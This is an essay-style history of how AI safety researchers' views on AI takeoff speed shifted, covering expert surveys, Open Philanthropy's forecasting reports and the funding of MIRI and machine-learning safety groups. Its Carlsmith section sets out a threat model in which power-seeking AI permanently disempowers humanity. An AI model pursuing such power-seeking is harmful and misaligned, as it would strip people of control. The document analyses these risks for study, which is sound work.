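| AI is vastly better than people at all professions within two years | 10% | 10% |
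| The same within thirty years | 50% | 60% |

A third question asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The share of respondents who thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct was 29% in 2016 and 33% in 2022. With a few hundred answers each time, the four-point difference could easily be chance, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the figure was back at 29% a year later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls the results since 2016 "remarkably stable".

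These estimates may have been stable for even longer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level. Even among attendees of conferences on building general AI, the median was only 15%. Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition of human-level AI than the later surveys did, so their 10% is only loosely comparable to the later 10%.

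Answers varied widely around these medians. In 2016, the middle half of answers to the two-year question ranged from 1% to 25% for vastly superior AI and from 5% to 50% for dramatically faster technology. Grace and colleagues described explosive progress as possible but improbable.

These results don't establish what machine-learning researchers thought about the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because the questions cover the period after AI can do every task, and the two men disagreed mostly about the years before that. A gradualist might give a low answer to the question about faster technology, because if AI has already sped up progress tenfold by the time it can do every task, there is less reason to expect another tenfold increase in the next two years. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up research much could give the same low answer.

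The surveys make it less likely that safety researchers shifted simply by following the wider field, whose answers hardly changed. Most machine-learning researchers had never expected an abrupt takeoff. If more of them moved into safety work and kept that opinion, the average view among safety researchers would have become more gradualist even if no one had changed their mind.

### What later studies add

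No published survey appears to have asked safety researchers directly about takeoff speed both before and after 2018. A 2022 poll at DeepMind covered related arguments, but only one team answered it. Claims about how many researchers changed their minds therefore rest on the 69% figure, what people wrote, and impressions.

Later studies have not filled the gap in evidence about safety researchers' views on takeoff speed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements, including one that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. None of the statements was about takeoff speed, and only about one in eleven respondents was a safety researcher.

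For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer talked to 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how they expected human-level AI to arrive and what might go wrong. Four thought a "hard takeoff" likely, meaning that AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence in months, days or hours, and one thought it unlikely. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other twelve can't be counted on either side. The sample was not meant to be representative, and nobody from MIRI took part, although the interviewer had approached several people there.

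A four-to-one count is too small to show what the field believed, but it is surprising if safety researchers had settled on slow takeoff by 2022. The details make it less contradictory. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought the world might go from near-normality to superhuman systems running out of control in less than a month, but his near-normal world could already contain large numbers of very smart AIs causing disruption. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Both considered the point when AI can do AI research very important. A researcher can therefore expect many visible intermediate stages and still expect the last one to be very quick, a view that neither "slow" nor "fast" fully describes.

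*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of it, but they differed widely on when and how quickly it would happen, and the academics were more sceptical than the people at leading companies. Most of the interviewees were not safety researchers, and only 25 of the 182 people invited were interviewed, so the study cannot show how opinion in the safety field had changed.

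Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems to themselves. Progress that was gradual for the people building AI could then be sudden for everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a related possibility, in which capabilities grow quickly inside laboratories while the economy takes much longer to change. So even a direct survey question would need to specify a definition of takeoff speed.

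## Open Philanthropy's reports and their assumption of continuity, 2020–2023

While the surveys largely did not measure researchers' views on takeoff speed, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) was producing long reports that made numerical forecasts about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) estimated that the foundation probably held most of the money in the field. Open Philanthropy called the reports worldview investigations because they covered the big questions behind its grant-making, such as when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive.

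Most of Open Philanthropy's reports from this period are not independent evidence that takeoff will be gradual, because they either start by assuming continuous progress or set the question aside. A probability distribution and a hundred pages of appendices can make a report look like such evidence.

### Cotra's model of when AI will arrive

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) presented a model for estimating when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI. Cotra asked readers not to share its charts widely and warned that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

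She began by asking how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
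| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything animal brains computed over the course of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | Far more than any anchor suggests | 10% |

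The horizon is how long a system has to work before its performance can be judged. It is about a second for predicting the next word and may be a year for a research project. The computation needed for training is the number of operations the network performs per second, times the length of each example in seconds, times the number of examples. With round numbers close to Cotra's, 10^16 operations a second and 10^13 examples, the total is 10^29 operations if each example lasts a second, about 4 × 10^32 if it lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10^36 if it lasts a year. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 operations.

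Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could buy in each future year. She assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed at about the same rate. She also assumed spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to about $200 billion and then grow only as fast as the economy. The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of her distribution below what a developer could buy that year.

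As a rough example, suppose the largest run in 2020 cost $5 million. By 2050 the price of computation would have halved twelve times, so the same budget would buy about 4,000 times as much. Better algorithms would add another factor of 4,000, and raising the budget to $200 billion would add a factor of 40,000. The result is equivalent to about 7 × 10^34 operations with 2020 algorithms, which is near the middle of Cotra's range. Her own calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

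Every input to this calculation changes smoothly. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra distinguished steady improvements in algorithms from "breakthrough" progress, which would turn an impossible training run into a feasible one. But algorithms enter the yearly calculation as a fixed halving time, which would not reflect an idea in 2035 that cut the compute needed for training a millionfold. A user of the model could allow for such an idea only in advance, by giving more weight to the anchors that require less compute. The 10% that Cotra held back covers the opposite possibility, that training requires much more compute than the anchors suggest.

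Her evidence for the halving time was thin, as she admitted. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She also used Christiano's summary of an older study by Grace, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at the narrow benchmarks in those studies but not yet at transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

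Cotra's model estimates when transformative AI will arrive but does not estimate takeoff speed. She assumed that inputs would grow smoothly but used a single threshold for transformative AI, so someone who believes in fast takeoff could accept all her numbers and still expect the world to look ordinary until a training run crosses the threshold. Anyone who cited the report as support for slow takeoff was citing an assumption rather than a finding.

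Some readers hardly noticed the model's starting assumptions. One commenter on the *Draft report on AI timelines* called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject, compared it to a climate model, and thought it made no assumptions, or only a few very plausible ones. The commenter suggested, for example, that someone who believed data was the real bottleneck could enter a slower trend. The model does allow that, but the change still replaces one smooth trend with another. David Roodman, who built Open Philanthropy's model of long-run economic growth, had reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, which gives some weight to each of several rival hypotheses.

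### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky attacked the method of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power in December 2021, in an imaginary dialogue with the roboticist Hans Moravec and then with Open Philanthropy. In 1988 Moravec had estimated that power and predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached his estimate in 2008, but nobody knew how to build a mind with them.

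Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first from a graph. He thought researchers would probably find a different method of building AI long before they had enough computing power for the one Cotra had modeled, and that this method would use computation differently. He therefore thought the brain was no better a guide to how much computation AGI would need than to how much electricity it would use.

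Cotra accounted for new methods by assuming that the computation needed for a given result halves steadily, and Yudkowsky tested that assumption on the past. If algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, they improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Someone with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should then have been able to reproduce the deep learning of 2021. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 had no standard way of turning more computation into better results. This is his best argument, and it applies directly to continuity, because a new method can make something possible that the old one could not do with any realistic amount of computation, and averaging that change into a yearly rate hides the jump.

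Yudkowsky was less convincing about the direction of the error. He called Cotra's date both uninformative and predictably too late. In his dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy objects that if her estimate doesn't give even a rough upper limit, he has no reason to call it too late. Yudkowsky conceded this but still held that the estimate was uninformative, and said he expected an earlier date because of his own views.

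Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied the same month. He thought Yudkowsky had wrongly given the impression that Cotra expected transformative AI to come from modern machine learning, and he considered her framework more useful for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. If today's methods would work by the 2050s, a better method can only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast as a soft upper limit, but it also means the model doesn't indicate whether progress will jump, since a sudden breakthrough in 2030 would be consistent with it.

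A minor character in the dialogue insists that Yudkowsky should, out of humility, move towards Open Philanthropy's picture of the future, including a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Cotra's model does not imply a slow takeoff, so Yudkowsky evidently saw the model and slow takeoff as parts of a single outlook.

A 2026 Astral Codex Ten post gave each side some credit. By then Cotra's date looked about twenty years too late, mostly because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected an improvement of about 30%. But the post found no new method of the kind Yudkowsky had seemed to predict, and concluded that Cotra had mostly been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. Yudkowsky had objected to that kind of verdict in advance, writing that people looking back from 2040 would no doubt find that everything had followed a trend, but that nobody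 could say beforehand which one. His objection is weaker in this case because Cotra had named effective computation as her measure in 2020. She badly underestimated its growth rate, though, and an error that large leaves less time to prepare than expected, even if progress never jumps.

### Growth as the measure of transformation

Roodman published his growth model, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, in 2020. It relates the growth of world output to its level:

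dY/dt = aY^(1+b) + random shocks

Output grows exponentially if b is zero and hyperbolically, as Christiano expected, if b is above zero. Under hyperbolic growth, output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman fitted the model to estimates going back to 10,000 BC and got a median date of 2047. He did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and that the equation leaves something out, such as limited natural resources.

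Roodman argued from data that growth had accelerated, but the smoothness of the path came from his choice of equation. The random shocks in the equation change output by small amounts from moment to moment, so the path can bend sharply but cannot jump. The recent data also fit an accelerating curve poorly. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson used Roodman's dataset to calculate that the doubling that ended in 1500 took 539 years and the one that ended in 1977 took 15, but the next took 23.

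In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, examined how AI might accelerate growth. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can replace human workers, companies can turn extra output directly into more AI workers, and the loop starts again. Davidson concluded that explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30% a year, was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. His mechanism explains why growth might accelerate once AI can do most work, but not how long AI would take to get from doing a little of the work to doing most of it.

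Open Philanthropy also often defined transformative AI through growth, for instance as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. This definition makes a gradual transition easier to imagine, because for growth to rise, companies have to buy AI, reorganise around it and sell what it produces, and people have to remain in charge long enough for statisticians to record the results. The definition doesn't exclude a jump, since growth could in principle go from 3% to 30% in a single year.

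Davidson acknowledged this weakness in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he cited Kokotajlo's objection to using output as a measure. He distinguished takeoff in AI's capabilities from takeoff in its impact and gave an extreme example, in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers everyone. He thought impact was probably more important but harder to forecast, so he concentrated on capabilities.

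### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, examined the danger itself. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true:

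| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems and afford them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, for example doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
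| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%.

He did not assume that progress would be continuous. He wrote that he was less focused than some earlier authors on very rapid gains, recursive self-improvement or one actor dominating the world. In a footnote, he added that he did not treat a discontinuous or concentrated takeoff as essential to the argument, though people sometimes do. He thought the basic reason for concern had stayed much the same: advanced AI agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were wrong, might have reason to disempower people.

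Takeoff speed matters most for Carlsmith's fifth premise, because people have less time to notice and correct a problem in a fast takeoff. If that premise were certain and the others stayed the same, his estimate of the risk would rise from 5% to about 13%. This is a large change, but smaller than the gap between his estimate and those of some of his reviewers. Speed could also affect the third and fourth premises, since developers learn more about alignment if they can study weaker systems for several years. The argument therefore works in a gradual takeoff, but someone who expects a sudden one has reason to put the risk well above 5%.

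Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the reviewers, agreed that the risk was at least 5% and thought the figure much too low. He used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
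| All three | 5% | 77% |

The two men differ most on the last premise, which includes the question of whether people could stop misaligned systems after deploying them. The answer depends partly on takeoff speed, and MIRI's staff generally expected people to have little time. But their estimates for the second premise also differ by a factor of nearly three, and that premise concerns the difficulty of alignment, on which people can disagree even if they expect the same takeoff speed.

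Soares also objected to multiplying the probabilities of a long list of premises, which can produce a low number simply because people don't like to give any single premise a very high probability. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while six at 95% give 74%. He thought it more natural to look at the many separate ways things could go wrong. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought the report treated safety as avoiding one catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this could lead reviewers to underestimate the risk.

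Carlsmith answered the general objection in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He agreed that a long chain of premises can mislead, but thought that refusing to break up a claim can hide how many things have to be true. In an appendix, he therefore restated the argument with fewer premises and reversed some of them so that a high probability meant safety. This is a sensible check, but each premise is still difficult to estimate.

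Critics who thought Carlsmith's estimate too high also focused on things other than takeoff speed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe requires a strong version of the claim that agents with many different goals would all have reason to seek power, and that the leading defences don't establish that version. If that is right, the case for catastrophe fails whether takeoff is fast or gradual.

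Karnofsky brought the reports to a much wider audience in the summer of 2021 with a series of blog posts, *The Most Important Century*. He used Roodman's and Davidson's work on growth and Cotra's forecast to argue that this century could decide humanity's long-term future. He focused on AI that could automate nearly all the work needed to advance science and technology, and gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Readers could learn these dates from the series without learning how little time Cotra had spent on algorithms. Karnofsky expected progress to become explosive once AI could do the research itself, so the series did not argue for slow takeoff.

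### Davidson's three years

Open Philanthropy did not publish a report specifically about takeoff speed until 2023, when the gradual view was already widespread. Davidson circulated a draft of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in January, and the foundation posted the summary in June. Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and counted a task as readily automatable if companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. At the 20% stage, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

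Davidson treated takeoff as a distance to cross at some speed. The distance is how much more effective computation it takes to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. Effective computation is the number of operations multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that the stronger AI would need 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

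The evidence for the distance was weak, as he said. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, a factor of about 100,000 in total. Human brains suggest a smaller factor. In the data he used, a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolated far beyond the data, a brain ten times as big would add about 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A network ten times as large might take about a hundred times as much computation to train.

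To estimate the speed, Davidson added up the growth in spending, in computation per dollar and in the quality of algorithms. Without help from AI, effective computation would grow about threefold a year on average, and crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. His full economic model includes further bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about twelve years. In the model, AI also takes over part of the research and raises economic output, which shortens the time to about five years. When he ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, the median was about three years.

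AI has such a large effect because people can concentrate on the tasks it hasn't automated. If AI automates half of all tasks and people move to the other half, they can put twice as much work into each remaining task, so output at least doubles. If AI automates 90% of tasks, output rises at least tenfold, and at 99% it rises at least a hundredfold. AI speeds up research in the same way, so the last part of the gap takes much less time to cross than the first.

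Davidson assumed from the start that capabilities rise continuously with effective computation. In his model, AI can do 20% of tasks at one level of effective computation and all of them at 10,000 times that level. Every simulated takeoff therefore passes through a stage, however brief, at which AI can do half the tasks. The three-year figure is a result of the model, because it depends on investment, automation and the width of the gap, but the existence of intermediate stages follows directly from the assumption of continuity.

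He stated this openly. Continuous improvement appears in his list of notable assumptions and again among the model's limitations, with a warning that takeoff could be fast even across a wide gap if progress turned out to be jumpy. He found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, but put about 6% on a discontinuity of more than ten years around the human level. This was one reason why his final estimates differed from the model's. He kept the median at three years but spread the range:

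| Chance that takeoff is at least this quick | Model | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

A researcher who thought a jump unlikely still put the chance that takeoff would last less than a year at more than one in five. He also expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in under a year, because AI able to do all the work of human researchers could multiply the effort going into improving algorithms more than tenfold.

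In a conclusion framed as a reply to Christiano, Davidson agreed that takeoff would probably be continuous but thought it might still be very fast. His median simulation results narrowly fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Five years before full automation, output is doubling every 8.4 years; two years before, every 2.4 years; and one year before, every eight months. Interpolating between these figures gives growth by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8 over the four years in Christiano's test. The narrow failure is weak evidence, because the medians come from different simulations and Davidson thought the growth figures too high, since the model has no delays in deploying AI. But a model that assumes continuous progress evidently doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

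In his strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson also suggested that AI would probably give clear warnings of misalignment only after it could do 20% of tasks, and that it could become able to kill everyone before it could do all of them. People would then have less than the full three years of takeoff to learn from those warnings.

Some critics expected slower progress. Trent Kannegieter offered five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them. Davidson also pointed out that AI had taken decades to pass through the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts, which fits poorly with a forecast that it will progress through most valuable tasks in less than ten years. He suggested, as one possible explanation, that the range in those games runs from amateurs to champions, while an economy depends on people skilled enough to be paid.

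His forecast also made the old labels harder to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* described the report as a model of what its author and others had been calling "slow" takeoff, and acknowledged that this was a poor name for something that might take three years.

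## New researchers and new money, 2015–2022

As well as writing reports, Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research centres, graduate students and independent groups from 2016. Over the same period, more people with a background in machine learning started to work on safety. The gradual view of takeoff could have spread because these newcomers already held it, or because Open Philanthropy preferred to fund people who did, even if nobody had won the argument.

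### The move towards machine learning

For many years MIRI was one of very few organisations doing technical work on AI risk. Its main programme, agent foundations, dealt with basic mathematical questions, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to check. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) started from ordinary machine learning instead. It covered accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and listed five practical research problems, such as how to stop a system from causing unwanted side effects. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford, and one, Christiano, at Berkeley.

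That November, Christiano argued that researchers should prioritize prosaic alignment, which assumes that people will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning. He thought there was a better than 10% chance that AGI would arrive without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Researchers could already write programs that might become very capable with enough computing power, so they could start looking for ways to align them. He also thought this kind of AGI was more likely if powerful AI came soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

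Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align such systems without first understanding intelligence much better. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. If the MIRI researchers were right, people needed to know, because they would have to agree not to build these systems.

His argument for prosaic alignment doesn't require a slow takeoff. He wrote that having AGI to experiment on might make alignment research only several times more efficient, since researchers would still lack the main ideas. Shah expected to learn much more from weaker systems. But if AGI will be a larger version of current systems, experiments on current systems are more likely to reveal its faults, and there will probably be many systems of intermediate strength along the way, as there would be in a slow takeoff.

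More organisations took up this kind of work over the next few years. Christiano finished his PhD in 2017 and joined OpenAI. According to AXRP, he eventually ran its language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). DeepMind also built up a safety team. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded the AI company Anthropic, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that does alignment experiments, opened the same year. According to Longterm Wiki's unofficial page *Redwood Research*, the non-profit quickly grew to ten staff, with Shlegeris, previously at MIRI, as chief technology officer.

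MIRI grew more slowly. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported only three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, and MIRI expected the total to reach six to eight by the end of 2019.

The available counts of safety researchers are rough:

| Date | Number of people | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 50–100 | First members of the Alignment Forum |
| 2019 | 100–200 | Newsletter subscribers who, by Shah's guess, could be safety researchers |
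| August 2020 | 135 | Researchers whom Clarke and colleagues invited to their survey |
| October 2021 | Several hundred | Everyone who had contributed to the Alignment Forum so far |

Each row describes a different group, and the last includes people who had left the field or only dabbled in it. An estimate for any one year could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, the field seems to have grown enough for newcomers to change its average opinion. For example, if half of 100 researchers in 2018 had expected a gradual takeoff, and 80% of 200 more who joined by 2022 did too, the share expecting one would have risen from 50% to 70% without anyone changing their mind.

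### Who got the money

These are Open Philanthropy's main grants to the organisations in this story:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI | $5.6 million over five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.7 million over two years |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |
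| 2021 | CHAI | $12 million over five years |
| 2021 | Redwood Research | $9.4 million |
| 2022 | Redwood Research | $10.7 million over 18 months |
| 2022 | ARC | $1.5 million in two grants |

MIRI received about $14.6 million in these four grants, so it is hard to argue that Open Philanthropy simply deprived the fast-takeoff side of money. However, the funder's reasons for each grant complicate that conclusion.

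In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It first asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent results, and one of its programme officers spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that the output reviewed was roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations".

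The advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had all just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (MIRI 2016). People who favoured one approach to safety were therefore helping to judge a rival one. One forum commenter suspected that they wanted to support their own approach. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

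But the known reasons for the small grant concern the quality and relevance of MIRI's research, not takeoff speed. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also asked for recent papers, partly because Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on some of the older ones. Open Philanthropy saw MIRI's unusual pessimism as an advantage, since it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches could fail.

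A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of the balance of its own advisers' opinions, but it thought there was now a better case that research so different from everyone else's might turn out to be extremely valuable.

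By 2020 the share was higher. MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant to date, which brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. Of this money, $1.46 million came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

These later grants are weaker evidence of the advisers' neutrality than their size suggests. Open Philanthropy set the amounts in 2019 and 2020 by combining the judgments of a committee that advised it on effective altruism organisations, so its technical advisers may have thought no better of MIRI's research than before. The grants do show that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund most of the work of an organisation whose leaders rejected gradual takeoff.

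Machine-learning work still received more money. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in its first year and then another $10.7 million. In two years Redwood received more than MIRI had received in five. CHAI received the earliest large grant, made in August 2016 to help establish AI safety as an academic field, and Open Philanthropy later renewed it for about twice the amount. Christiano's own organisation, ARC, received much less. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, a copy of the funder's records, lists $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million that November.

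Open Philanthropy also helped pay for research on takeoff itself, at very little cost. It gave $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts, the group that published one of the two best-known cases against a sudden jump, to work on strategic questions about AI. The grant renewed Open Philanthropy's December 2016 support and went through MIRI, the leading organisation on the fast-takeoff side.

### The OpenAI grant and the personal ties

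The largest grant in the table was $30 million to OpenAI, an AI developer. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted to be close to such an organisation. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so the grant can't simply be counted as funding for safety research.

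Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Open Philanthropy did not name the person who investigated the grant, and its account doesn't mention anyone stepping aside because of these ties.

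A year before he published *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano, the leading gradualist, was advising the field's biggest funder and living with its director, Karnofsky. He had an unusually good opportunity to explain his views to people who decided on grants. The disclosure does not show that anyone made a grant because of those views. Karnofsky and Christiano may also have become friends partly because they already agreed about AI, in which case the friendship had less influence than it appears.

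### The fellowship

From 2018 Open Philanthropy also paid for PhD students in machine learning who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a central part of their research:

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Approximate funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.1–1.2 million |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.3 million |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1.0–1.3 million |
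| 2022 | – | 11 | $1.8 million |

The ranges reflect small differences between Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* and the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of the grant money. Applications roughly doubled in 2020, which suggests that many more machine-learning students were interested in the subject, or at least in funding for their degrees.

Open Philanthropy said it chose fellows for their academic ability, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in the long-term impact of AI. It did not list any opinion about takeoff among its criteria, and it let fellows decide which research would be most valuable. It described the 2021 fellows' interests as including using language to interpret machine-learning models, inferring people's goals from their actions, and fairness in systems that make decisions in several stages. These topics are worth studying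 whether takeoff is gradual or sudden.

The programme could still have favoured the gradual view without anyone intending it, because it recruited from machine learning, where few people had expected an abrupt takeoff. But it supported only 41 people in five years, and most of them were still students when Clarke and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI to support programmers who were considering a move into AI safety, through a grant that Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists as $150,000. Those programmers would presumably have heard MIRI's side of the argument first.

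### MIRI stops explaining itself

While the machine-learning side was growing, MIRI decided to publish less. On 22 November, Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that insights about alignment could also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI's researchers had noticed that this worry made them avoid whole areas of thought, and that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

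Soares also thought early results were of little use to outsiders. He compared them to the laboratory notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism by intuition. Most scientists, he thought, could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned Faraday's findings into a few equations. Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to hire people, get useful criticism and raise money. In a footnote he added that MIRI's senior staff, himself included, had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why, and that they no longer made it a priority to try.

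Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told the news site Axios that MIRI's decision would at least give the community data about the consequences of such a step (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). It probably meant that people heard even less of the case for fast takeoff. The policy applied to research results, so MIRI's staff could still have written an essay on takeoff speeds, but an organisation that has stopped trying to explain itself is unlikely to spend months on one.

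Money may have contributed to this silence. Soares wrote that the policy had become workable partly because funding was less of a bottleneck than before. Hanson was harsher in his 2019 interview, which Bergal quoted. He complained that once Yudkowsky and others had funding and recognition, they stopped engaging with critics, except for high-status people who made passing remarks about their work. Open Philanthropy was only one of MIRI's donors, but its grants may have indirectly helped the gradual view by making it easier for that view's main opponents to stay out of the debate.

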